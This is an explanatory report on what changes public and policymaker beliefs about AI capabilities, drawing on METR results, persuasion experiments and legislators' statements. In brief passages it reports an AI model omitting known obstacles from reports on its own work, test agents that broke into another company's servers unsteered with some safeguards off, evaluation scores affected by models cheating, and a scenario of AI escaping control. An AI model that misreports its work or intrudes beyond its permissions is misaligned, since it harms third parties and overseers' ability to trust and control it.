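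The Forecasting Research Institute's survey can't be used to judge whether METR's result for Mythos changed panellists' views, because METR added the result only three days before the survey closed. Many other results came out over the previous nine months, and in that time 74% of the panellists who answered both times moved by no more than one point on a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute).

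Some experts changed their minds after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised, and that he now expects this research to be fully automated sooner. But he already trusted METR and took the possibility of full automation seriously. Another reader, who doubts that AI progress will suddenly run away, said the report was "missing too much", according to Mother Jones.

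Other sceptics want a different kind of evidence. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, says that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators. A better benchmark is unlikely to impress him much, but he might respond to data on what companies pay for AI and what they get for it. It therefore makes sense to ask sceptics which evidence they would accept before presenting any.

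A cheap experiment could test what makes a published evaluation convincing. Researchers would show people the same result, with or without examples of the model's failures, and attribute it to a company or an independent tester. They would then ask all participants how often the model would succeed at ten named tasks and compare the answers with measured success rates.

### Are capability warnings advertising?

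Many sceptics suspect that a company that calls its AI dangerous is boasting about how powerful it is. The motive is plausible, since Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and investors may well like hearing that its models are speeding up their own development.

Companies use evaluation scores to sell their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it claimed a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Because those numbers are public, anyone can check how much the difference could matter. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, perfect marks on the missing nine would have raised its score by 3.7 points, and Astra would still have led. The lead may well have been real, even though OpenAI was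 using it to advertise.

However, companies also publish some results that make their products less appealing to customers. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model is more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Naam based most of his case against the forecasts on OpenAI's figures for failures at real tasks.

A company may also have reasons to understate what its AI can do. Anthropic has said it will have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI doubles the pace of its research. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point, while METR's estimate for October was roughly a doubling. Progress between August and October may explain the difference. Still, if Anthropic had wanted only to impress investors, it could have made the bigger claim first.

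Sceptics are right to give a company's unsupported warning little weight, for the same reason that its unsupported boast barely changed the reader's mind in the earlier example of Bayes' rule. But the charge that such a warning is advertising concerns the company's motives, and it is much weaker once somebody without a stake has repeated the test. Anthropic could have answered the charge better by letting METR publish more of the evidence. The company says this would have helped its competitors, which may be true, but outsiders can't check that either. Unless laws require evaluations, a company will usually decide how much of the evidence sceptics see.

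## What works when a belief is tied to identity?

Specific facts change beliefs tied to identity more than people often assume, though usually only a little. A few minutes of argument with an AI system can change them more. Neither approach reliably changes which policies people support.

This evidence comes from studies of climate change, vaccines, conspiracy theories and party politics, not beliefs about what AI can do. AI should be an easier subject in that doubting its abilities isn't yet much a part of any group's identity, but it is harder in that a correction can be out of date within months, whereas the facts about climate change stay the same for decades.

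### Correcting the facts

For years, many communicators feared a "backfire effect", in which correcting people entrenches their mistakes. This fear came mostly from *When Corrections Fail* (2010), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. Students read a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion, and some versions added that investigators had found none. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people argue against an unwelcome fact in their heads, and so come away with more reasons for their old view.

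Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably backfired. Nyhan and Reifler then joined them for *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), about Donald Trump's campaign claims. His supporters accepted corrections of his claims about crime but liked him just as much as before.

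Researchers have found a similar split between beliefs and intentions about vaccines. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (2014), Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues studied 1,759 American parents and told some of them that there was no evidence linking the measles vaccine to autism. Fewer of those parents then believed in the link, but the ones most hostile to vaccines became less inclined to vaccinate.

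The AI equivalent would be an office manager who learns that a model can do much of her team's paperwork and decides never to let them use it. The correction would still have succeeded if its aim was to make her belief accurate.

*The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* is a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz of results from 27,996 people. PsyPost reports that disputing a theory's particular dates and numbers tended to work better than encouraging general scepticism, and that offering another explanation of the events helped. So a correction for someone who thinks chatbots look up their answers should explain how a model can work through a problem whose answer nobody has published, as well as saying that the belief is wrong.

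### Saying that experts agree

Most people can't check climate science themselves, so they reasonably treat agreement among scientists as a clue to what is true. Many also underestimate that agreement, a mistake communicators can try to correct.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues, tested consensus messages on 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. This raised their estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations, which would put about 68% of them above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Their own belief in climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which would put 52% to 54% above the control group's average. The message did not directly raise support for public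 action. Encouragingly, it worked better on right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists, who had more to learn about what the scientists thought.

A message like this needs a consensus to report, and on AI one exists for some measured results. Developers, outside testers and even critics such as Marcus accept that AI systems have solved hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. Nobody has polled researchers on that statement, so a communicator shouldn't attach a percentage to it.

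Experts have no such agreement about timelines. In Field's survey, 42% of AI professionals thought AGI was too distant to worry about. "Experts agree that AGI is coming soon" would therefore be false, and a sceptic could easily find that out and then doubt the true claim about mathematics as well. It would be better to say "Experts agree on what it did on this test, but they disagree about what happens next."

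### Choosing who says it

People may accept an unwelcome fact more easily from someone on their own side, perhaps because doing so is less socially risky and because they trust that person more. Both explanations support choosing a messenger from the audience's own side.

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested this outside the laboratory in *Shifting Republican views on climate change through targeted advertising* (2021). For a month, Republicans in two competitive congressional districts saw online videos about climate change from speakers including a retired Air Force general and a former Republican congressman. Surveys of 1,600 people suggest that the campaign raised Republicans' understanding that climate change is real, human-caused and harmful by several percentage points.

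Vaccine research can measure what people do as well as what they say. In *Using Donald Trump's COVID-19 vaccine endorsement to give public health a shot in the arm* (2022), Bradley Larsen and colleagues made a 27-second YouTube ad from a clip of Trump recommending the vaccine and showed it in 1,014 randomly chosen counties. They estimate that the ad led to about 104,000 extra vaccinations for about $100,000. That is cheap, at about $1 per extra vaccination, but the average gain was only about 103 per county.

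On AI, a critic of the companies is probably a better messenger than a developer. Take the reader from the earlier example of Bayes' rule, who gives a 20% probability to the claim that a model can do some job. A company's announcement raised that to 22% and an independent tester's to 69%. Suppose a well-known critic now concedes the point, and the reader thinks the critic would do so 60% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false:

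(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.03 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.144 ≈ 83%

However, a critic of AI companies who warns that AI could kill everyone would not convince many doubters, because they think such warnings are advertising. Narayanan would be more convincing when he says that capability has risen sharply, because he spends much of his time arguing that its effects will come slowly. For illustrators, the best messenger may be another illustrator who refuses to use image generators but admits that they have become good.

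A critic should write his own statements, because the people who trusted him will soon stop seeing him as a critic if he reads out a developer's text.

### Affirming values first

In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (2000), Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele had students read evidence against their views on capital punishment. Students who had first written about a value that mattered to them judged the evidence more openly. The theory is that people who feel secure about who they are have less need to defend one opinion.

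*Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), by Benjamin Lyons and colleagues, brings together later experiments on self-affirmation by separate research teams. The teams used different exercises and consistently found little effect on policy views, factual beliefs or conspiracy beliefs.

An organiser could ask translators to write about the value of their craft before showing them what a model can do, but there is little reason to expect this to help. Showing them a second translation would be a better use of the time.

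### A long conversation without judgement

Deep canvassing is a doorstep conversation in which the canvasser listens without judging, tells a personal story and invites one in return. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied 501 voters in Miami. Some talked with a canvasser for about ten minutes about transgender people and about times they had been judged for being different themselves, while others talked about recycling. Prejudice against transgender people was lower in the first group, and the difference was still there three months later.

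Kalla and Broockman's larger follow-up, *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), compared versions of the conversation among 6,869 voters. Arguments alone had no effect on attitudes toward immigration, but adding the exchange of stories shifted them by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months.

These conversations changed how people felt about a group, which is different from correcting a factual mistake. A personal story can't establish whether a model can check a tax return. The method is more suitable for finding out why someone says that AI is useless. They may have been made redundant, had a drawing stolen, or had a bad experience with a chatbot in 2023. These people need different replies, and the one who had a bad experience with a chatbot could try a newer model.

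### Eleven methods in one tournament

Researchers usually test a favourite method by itself, so it is hard to say which works best. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, compared 11 methods proposed by experts, testing them on 59,440 people in 63 countries.

The most effective method depended on the outcome measured. Making climate change feel close to home raised belief the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Stirring up negative emotions raised people's willingness to share information by 12.1%. None of the methods got people to do more of a tedious task that led to real trees being planted, and several made them do less. The benefits were largely confined to people who weren't climate sceptics.

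For AI, the closest equivalent to the method that worked best for changing belief would be showing people what a model can do in their own occupation. The 12.1% figure is a reason not to judge a campaign by its shares, since a frightening video about AI could spread widely without making anyone's estimate of what AI can do more accurate.

### Arguing with an AI system

The largest effects come from conversations with an AI model. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence for three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something else.

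On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 in another. The fall in the first experiment had not faded two months later. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview, although the true figure could be anywhere from just above zero to 11. The method has also worked on antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are closely tied to group identity.

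Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. Only 27% of those who argued with the model in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton said that the longings behind such beliefs remain, and compared a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry.

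In 2026, *Science* published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan explains that the paper's researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September cover 2,044 people and still show a fall of about 20%. Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. The main finding seems sound, but the figures above come from the original paper and may change slightly.

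To find out why the dialogues work, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time. They warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, told the model to inform rather than persuade, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect, but telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments did. Rapport and storytelling, which matter so much in door-to-door canvassing, had no comparable link to how much people's beliefs changed.

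The individual comparisons are less precise than that summary suggests. Most of the altered versions had about 130 people each. The researchers had planned for enough people to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

Dialogues change political opinions much less. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes experiments by Lisa Argyle and colleagues in which a model moved the opinions of nearly 3,700 people on immigration and school curricula by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither a debate nor a message tailored to the reader's demographics did better than one generic paragraph. A therapist-style interview, in which the model asked reflective questions, was often the least effective.

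How much to spend on border security is partly a matter of values, so facts can't settle it. What an AI model can do is a factual question, so beliefs about AI capabilities are more like the conspiracy theories in this respect. Argyle's study also tailored its messages to who people were, while the messages in Costello's responded to the reasons people gave. Doubters' reasons for thinking AI is weak don't vary much, so a good web page that addressed "it's a fancy search engine", "it's only text prediction", "it made things up when I tried it", "progress has stopped" and "that's marketing" would answer most of what people say on forums.

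The studies measured different things in different units, so this table can't rank the methods. Few of the methods in it have evidence of both lasting change and change among the people most attached to the belief.

| Method | Effect | How long | Among the people most attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction (Wood and Porter) | People's answers moved towards the facts | Not established | No reliable backfire |
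| Expert consensus (Većkalov and colleagues) | Belief up 0.06–0.10 standard deviations | Not established | Worked better on the right and on the distrustful |
| Own-side messenger (Goldberg and colleagues) | Up several percentage points | Not established | Worked among Republicans as a whole |
| Affirming values (Lyons and colleagues) | Little or none | Nothing to track | No clear benefit |
| Deep canvassing (Kalla and Broockman) | Attitudes shifted by 0.08 standard deviations | At least four months | Unclear |
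| Best of 11 climate methods for belief (Vlasceanu and colleagues) | Belief up 2.3% | Not established | Little effect on sceptics |
| AI dialogue (Costello and colleagues) | Belief down 12–17 points out of 100 | Two months | About 6 points |

### When people distrust the machine

Whether people know a message comes from an AI seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,601 Americans the same policy messages and varied only the stated author. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 points, with no significant difference between an "expert AI model" and a human expert, though few people had firm views on the subjects, such as paying college athletes. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025)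 found that the dialogues also reduce these beliefs in people who think the AI is a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, not because of it.

Which political side people think an AI model favours matters more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception they held, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, with GPT-4.1. Before the conversation, some read that the model's training data leaned towards the other party. The strongest version of this message added true facts about donations by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

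Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, which is 28% less (margin of error 16% to 40%). Among people who had agreed strongly, 34% reversed their view without the warning and 22% with it. People who had read the warning stayed engaged, writing and arguing more than those who hadn't.

The warning may have reduced persuasion by somewhat more than 28%. People chosen for holding an extreme view tend to give a milder answer the second time anyway, and the experiment couldn't separate out this change because everyone discussed their misconception with the model. If 0.2 of the fall would have happened without any conversation, the warning removed 0.34 out of 1.0, or 34%, which still leaves most of the effect.

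A milder warning made almost no difference to people's misconceptions. One group read that AI systems can be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not as the last word on contested issues. According to DiGiuseppe and Robison, the group's misconceptions ended up 0.03 points higher than those of people who had read no warning, a difference that could easily be chance. An organisation that uses a chatbot to inform people can therefore probably be frank about the chatbot's limits without making it much less effective.

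### Could an AI system argue for its own abilities?

A chatbot could argue that AI capabilities are not overstated, but it would not be a credible source. It would be speaking for a company that sells chatbots, and people who detest the company would notice that without being told. There was no such conflict of interest when GPT-4.1 argued about tax cuts. These people may still be persuadable, since in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiments, even people with minimal trust in AI shifted their beliefs by about 10 points. But those conversations were about topics such as the moon landing, not about AI itself.

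A model also has limited information about its own abilities. Its developer collects most of its training data before anyone can test the finished model, so unless it can search or someone supplies the test results, its answers may describe the abilities of earlier models. Its answers might just as easily overstate what it can do.

New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes how researchers had a chatbot discuss the attempted assassination of Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025 within days of each event. They instructed it to say when there wasn't enough information to draw a conclusion. A chatbot that discusses AI should also say when the evidence is insufficient, and it should work from a dated list of independent test results that includes the failures.

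Someone who thinks AI can't do anything, but finds a model's argument convincing, has seen that it can argue well and should give up the idea that its output is random. But the argument doesn't show whether the model can do her accounts, and fluent models can argue for false claims too.

It is better for the model to do a task than to say that it can. If a user asks whether it can reconcile two spreadsheets, it should offer to try, say where it is most likely to make mistakes, and show the user how to check the result. Costello and colleagues suggest in their later paper that a person with the same facts might be nearly as persuasive as the AI in an argument. An AI system can help that person find the facts beforehand, and the person can check them.

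### "You can hate it, but it isn't weak"

Some people who worry about AI propose leaving hostile listeners' dislike of it alone, or even sharing it, and disputing only the claim that AI is weak. One writer on an AI safety forum suggests that people find it easier to believe in a capable villain than in a capable neutral tool. Another commenter would like the popular insults about AI to stay insulting but stop implying that it can't do anything.

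Nobody seems to have tested this on AI, but part of it has good support. Trump's supporters could accept a correction about crime because it didn't require them to stop liking Trump. Someone who hates AI companies should likewise find a test result easier to accept if they aren't also asked to admire those companies. If DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued more because they thought the model was on the other side, then not sounding like the other side should help.

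Sympathy alone probably won't persuade anyone. In the conspiracy experiments, calling the exchange a debate made little difference to how much people changed their minds, as long as it contained facts. Leaving someone's dislike of AI unchallenged helps mostly by keeping the conversation on the one claim that evidence can settle.

Suppose Ruth, a court interpreter, tells her brother-in-law Sam over dinner that AI is a con. She says that it steals people's work, that she doesn't trust the men who run it at all, and that it's only autocomplete, so it can't do anything without someone guiding it.

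Sam doesn't much like the companies either, and says so before telling Ruth he thinks she's wrong about the last part. In July, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and as far as anyone outside can tell, no person was steering them. Ruth says this sounds like an advertisement. Sam replies that the hacked company announced the break-in first, that OpenAI hadn't noticed for days, and that outside researchers later investigated.

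Sam also tells Ruth that the story involved hundreds of agents, that some of the usual safeguards were off, and that some agents had more computing power than a customer can buy. "You can't tell from that whether the thing on your phone could interpret at a trial," he says. Ruth agrees that it's a good burglar but still doesn't want it in a courtroom. Sam says he doesn't either, at least until somebody has tried it on real hearings and counted the mistakes.

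Ruth has given up one false belief and kept the rest of her views, several of which Sam shares. He chose a case that embarrassed the company, which addressed the suspicion that it was marketing, and he pointed out the case's weaknesses before she could find them. He could have told her that AI would take her job within two years, and she might have remembered that for longer, but he doesn't know that it's true.

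The approach becomes dishonest if the speaker only pretends to share the dislike. If Sam had admired OpenAI, the honest reply would have been, "I disagree with you about the companies, but leave that aside." The approach suits private citizens better than officials, because a civil servant who tells the public they are right to hate an industry has taken a side. Officials can instead say that people can decide for themselves whether to like AI.

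Sam's remark about the phone matters too, because Ruth could as easily overestimate AI after hearing about the burglary as she underestimated it before.

### Should governments or companies do this at all?

Citizens are supposed to direct their government, so there is something wrong with a government paying to change what they think. This objection is strongest against private conversations with a persuasive chatbot. Each person would hear a different argument, no journalist or opposition party could see them all, and a government could later use the same system to promote a falsehood. The people in Costello's experiments had agreed to take part in a study, but someone who asks a council's chatbot about bin collections has not.

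The objection is much weaker against publishing and explaining a test result. Governments already tell people about flood risks and medicines, and saying nothing about AI would leave the subject to companies with products to sell.

Fortunately, the evidence suggests that honesty costs little. The dialogues still worked when the researchers disclosed the AI's purpose, and when they told it to inform people and not to persuade them. A public agency could therefore accept some strict rules without losing much:

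- It says who paid for the message and what it is for.
- It publishes every message, including a chatbot's instructions and the facts it works from.
- It answers the reasons people give, and doesn't use their personal data to guess which argument will get past them.
- It corrects overestimates of AI as readily as underestimates.
- It keeps information about what AI can do separate from campaigns for or against a policy.

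The fourth rule is the best check on motives, because an agency that tells people only that AI is stronger than they think is promoting something, even if each statement is true.

Officials can also be wrong about AI capabilities. The facts about the moon landing were settled long ago, but METR's time-horizon estimates for a single model this year ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. A government that used the higher estimate to persuade doubters would have had to correct itself later. Where testers disagree, officials should say so without arguing for one result.

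Companies deserve stricter treatment because they profit when people think their products are powerful. If a developer's chatbot brings up its own abilities unasked, regulators should treat that as advertising. A user who asks whether the chatbot can do a job should get an honest answer, including how often it fails.

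## How do policymakers change their minds about AI?

Officials who plan to inform the public about AI must first form their own view of it, and they do so under different conditions from the public. A legislator has staff to read for her and lobbyists eager to explain the subject, but she also has very little time, a party line to consider, and good reasons to say things she doesn't believe.

A policymaker's private belief about what AI can do and her public position can change separately. A senator might learn that AI agents are better than he thought and keep calling them overhyped because his party has promised not to regulate them. Another might drop the word "overhyped" when her party does, without looking at any test results.

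In experiments, policymakers usually revise their estimates when they see good evidence on a nonpartisan subject, but politicians misread simple tables when the subject is one that parties fight over. Hardly any of this research is about AI.

### Treasury staff and a savings trial

American states run college savings accounts, and many offer families a small sum for opening one. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, tested whether these payments persuade people to open accounts. With the Illinois State Treasurer's Office, they emailed 7,500 residents, offering some $10, $50 or $100 and the rest nothing. Four people opened an account, including one who had been offered nothing. A second round of 150,000 emails produced 21 accounts.

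In May 2024, before announcing any results, the researchers asked people registered for a conference of state treasury offices to guess how the first round had gone. Of about 1,200 people invited, 143 took part. The participants were staff who work on savings programmes and similar products, not elected politicians. A guess close to the truth could win them a $25 voucher. On average, they predicted that 5% of the 1,875 people offered no incentive would open an account, or about 94 people.

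A random half of the participants then saw the results of the first round. Everyone forecast the results of the second round and divided an imaginary $100,000 among four uses. In October, 1,200 members of the public took a similar survey.

| | Officials, no results | Officials, shown results | Public, no results | Public, shown results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected effect of the best incentive on sign-ups, in percentage points | 19.5 | 1.1 | 34.5 | 4.6 |
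| Money for a larger version of the trial | $19,400 | $13,100 | $27,300 | $18,000 |
| Money to repeat it on other people | $30,400 | $22,800 | $26,600 | $20,800 |
| Money to test a different idea | $20,500 | $30,900 | $23,300 | $32,300 |
| Money for existing programmes | $29,800 | $33,300 | $22,800 | $28,900 |

The officials who saw the results expected far less of the incentives, but still overestimated them. The best incentive raised sign-ups by about 0.03 points in the second round. The public started out more hopeful and also lowered its expectations. Funding preferences changed less than beliefs. The officials shifted about $10,000 towards testing a different idea, and the small rise in their spending on existing programmes could be due to chance.

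Officials were slower to draw a general lesson. Later in the survey, Briscese and List asked how well such incentives work in general. Members of the public who had seen the results were much more likely to say that they don't work. There is only weak evidence that officials changed their minds in the same way, and those whose own organisations used incentives were less inclined than other officials to call them ineffective. They may have known of better trials, or they may not have wanted to believe that their own programme was ineffective. Similarly, an official who sees a model summarise court cases well might accept that result and still insist that AI is no use in her department.

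Briscese and List also conclude that disappointing results make officials less interested in experiments, but this is doubtful. Officials who had seen the results put their chance of joining a meeting about research at 60%, compared with 67% for the others, and 4% of them clicked on links about running trials, compared with 11% of the others. Each difference could be due to chance, and the officials who had seen the results wanted to spend more on new trials.

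But officials have reason to fear bad results. Members of the public thought their state treasurer's office was less competent after seeing bad trial results, although a short explanation of why such trials matter partly reversed this effect. A department that tests a chatbot and publishes a poor score might lose trust in the same way.

### Mayors and development officials

Elected politicians can respond to evidence too. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. Most of the officials then saw the result of a real study from another country. On average, their new estimate gave about two-thirds of the weight to their old belief and one-third to the study. They gave more weight to larger studies. However, 28%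 did not change their estimate, and 15% moved away from the study's result.

Giving a study only a third of the weight may be reasonable, because a study in Jamaica may be a poor guide to a town in Brazil. But it suggests that one briefing will seldom be enough. Suppose an official thinks a model can do 20% of her office's routine tasks, and a good test puts the figure at 60%. If she gave the test a third of the weight, she would move to 33%. The officials in Brazil gave a second study about a quarter of the weight. If she did the same, a second test with the same result would move her to 40%.

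Hjort and colleagues also tested whether evidence changes what governments do. They randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 38% came. In the control group, 32% of towns were sending such letters 15 to 24 months later. A mayor's attendance raised the chance that a town sent them by 10 percentage points.

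This is a large effect for 45 minutes. But the letters are cheap and simple, and Brazilian mayors have a lot of power to act alone. By contrast, someone who convinces one legislator that AI is more capable than she thought must still convince other legislators before any law changes.

Vivalt and Coville surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023). Only about a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. The policymakers expected more from development programmes than the researchers did and were more certain of their expectations, although they knew the research less well.

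As a group, the participants gave more weight to results that were better than they expected, and too little weight to how uncertain a result was. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after reading six typical studies, someone with these biases would expect an effect about 9% larger than they should, and their range of likely values would be 31% too narrow. The evidence for both biases weakens in some versions of the analysis, and Hjort and colleagues found no sign that the officials they studied gave more weight to good news.

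For AI, the bigger problem is probably that policymakers neglect uncertainty. An official who hears a model's time horizon may remember the number of hours but forget how wide the range around it was. Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more sensibly to sample sizes than to confidence intervals, so it might help to also report how few long tasks the estimate is based on.

### Danish councillors and a political question

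Danish politicians were much worse at interpreting evidence when it bore on a party dispute. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) gave 954 city councillors tables like the ones in Kahan's gun experiment. One table had invented figures on how many parents were satisfied with each of two schools. Councillors had to calculate the percentages themselves to identify the better school, which had satisfied 84% of parents rather than 75%.

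When the labels were "A" and "B", about three-quarters of the councillors chose correctly. Other councillors saw the labels "public" and "private", for either schools or road maintenance. Among those with the strongest views on private provision, between 84% and 98% chose correctly when the correct answer fit their views, and between 38% and 61% did when it conflicted with them.

More evidence did not narrow the gap between the two camps. In one version of a further experiment, the gap grew from 28 to 50 points as the number of results rose from one to five, mostly because councillors who liked the answer got better at finding it. The gap also grew in the other version, but that could have been due to chance.

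Asking politicians to defend their answers made them more biased. Christensen and Moynihan told some councillors that they would have to write an argument suitable for someone who disagreed. This cut the share who found the right answer from 57% to 44% among councillors who would welcome it least, while the share rose from 92% to 98% among those who would welcome it most. The same request seemed to make ordinary citizens less biased, though that result is uncertain.

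The request for reasons had no effect on councillors elected within the previous year, perhaps because politicians learn on the job to treat such a request as the start of a debate.

### Why the results differ

The subject probably explains most of the difference. Few voters care whether a savings account comes with $50, while Danish parties have argued for decades about private firms in public services. Being elected doesn't explain it, since the Brazilian mayors were elected too.

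The experiments also measured different things. The treasury staff and the mayors gave numerical estimates in private and could win prizes for accuracy. The Danish councillors had to say whether the public or the private side had done better, and some may have relied on what they already knew about schools instead of reading the table. Misreading a table also doesn't necessarily show whether a councillor changed or kept a belief.

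"How many of these 50 tasks can this model do?" is still much like the question about savings accounts, but "Is AI overhyped?" could become more like the question about schools if the parties take sides. Anyone briefing a politician should therefore ask the first question in private.

### What legislators think about AI

There is little direct evidence on how policymakers change their minds about AI. No one appears to have surveyed national legislators on what they think a named AI system can do. Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues surveyed US local officials in 2022 and 2023, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Between the two surveys, the share of Republican officials who supported regulation grew to a majority. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same period, but the timing alone can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, or that these officials had come to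 think AI was more capable.

For an experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 state legislators about AI policy before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT. Stories were about as good as expert information at getting legislators to engage with the material. But the experiment measured attention, so it doesn't show whether legislators believed what they read.

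Briefings and hearings are even harder to interpret. Organisers of the demonstrations for lawmakers didn't report what members had believed beforehand. At a hearing of the House committee on China in June 2025, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of its own AI. Asking that doesn't commit her to an answer, and staff often draft such questions.

Changes of position leave a clearer record, and many have little to do with AI's capabilities. In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it, then said she would have voted no if she had known about that provision. By her own account, she changed her position because she found out what was in the bill, though she also said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

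Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise on the ban with Ted Cruz, its main champion, but abandoned the deal almost at once, saying the wording was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with Cruz in the majority. Changed views of AI's capabilities are unlikely to explain the vote, because AI did not become much more capable that week and the 99 senators surely didn't agree about how capable it was.

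A policymaker can also take a forecast seriously without changing position. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In May, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he was worried about AI and had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems quickly surpass people and may escape their control. When Douthat asked about a pause, Vance replied that China might not pause if the United States did. He may already have held these views in February.

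### Officials who said the fears were wrong

In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a lukewarm reception, two White House advisers said events had disproved predictions of rapid progress. David Sacks wrote that the "doomer narratives" were wrong, because the leading companies' models performed about equally well and none had improved itself into a superintelligence. Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong.

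Sacks was right that no company had pulled far ahead, but that can be true however fast all of them are improving. Krishnan's claim was weaker, because one disappointing launch was too little to establish it. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, had a time horizon about five times as long by METR's estimates. Those estimates are very uncertain and don't show that AGI is near, but they are not what one would expect if progress had stalled.

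In November 2025, Sacks cited a newspaper report that AI investment accounted for half of American economic growth, and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. This is not evidence that he had changed his mind about AI's capabilities, because a person could say the same whether they expected AI to improve quickly or slowly. To detect a change, someone would have needed to ask him the same forecasting question in August and again in November.

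### Who should advise them?

A single briefing on AI will soon be out of date, so legislators need ongoing advice. No experiment has compared the main sources of this advice, and the ratings below are judgements.

| Source | Speed | Independence | Likely use by a sceptical member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in the member's office | Hours or days | Depends on who pays them | High, if the member chose them |
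| Legislative science office | Weeks to more than a year | High, if the parties share control | Fairly high |
| Government AI institute | Weeks, sometimes before a model's release | Answers to ministers and needs companies' cooperation | Depends on who is in power |
| International scientific panel | Months to a year | Independent of any one company or country | Low among members who distrust international bodies |

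Technical staff can answer questions before a vote, but many offices can't afford them. Philanthropists fund fellowship programmes that fill some of the gap in Congress. In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for one such programme, and critics objected that this gave its concerns too much influence. A sceptical member could avoid this problem by hiring her own technologist, though she might choose one who agrees with her.

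Congress had a science office, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. The two parties had equal numbers on its board, which made its reports hard to dismiss as partisan, but the reports often took more than a year to produce. A new Republican majority closed the office as part of wider budget cuts. The UK Parliament's equivalent publishes briefings, typically four pages long, that outside experts review. Even if a briefing takes only four months, the best models' time horizons could double in that time.

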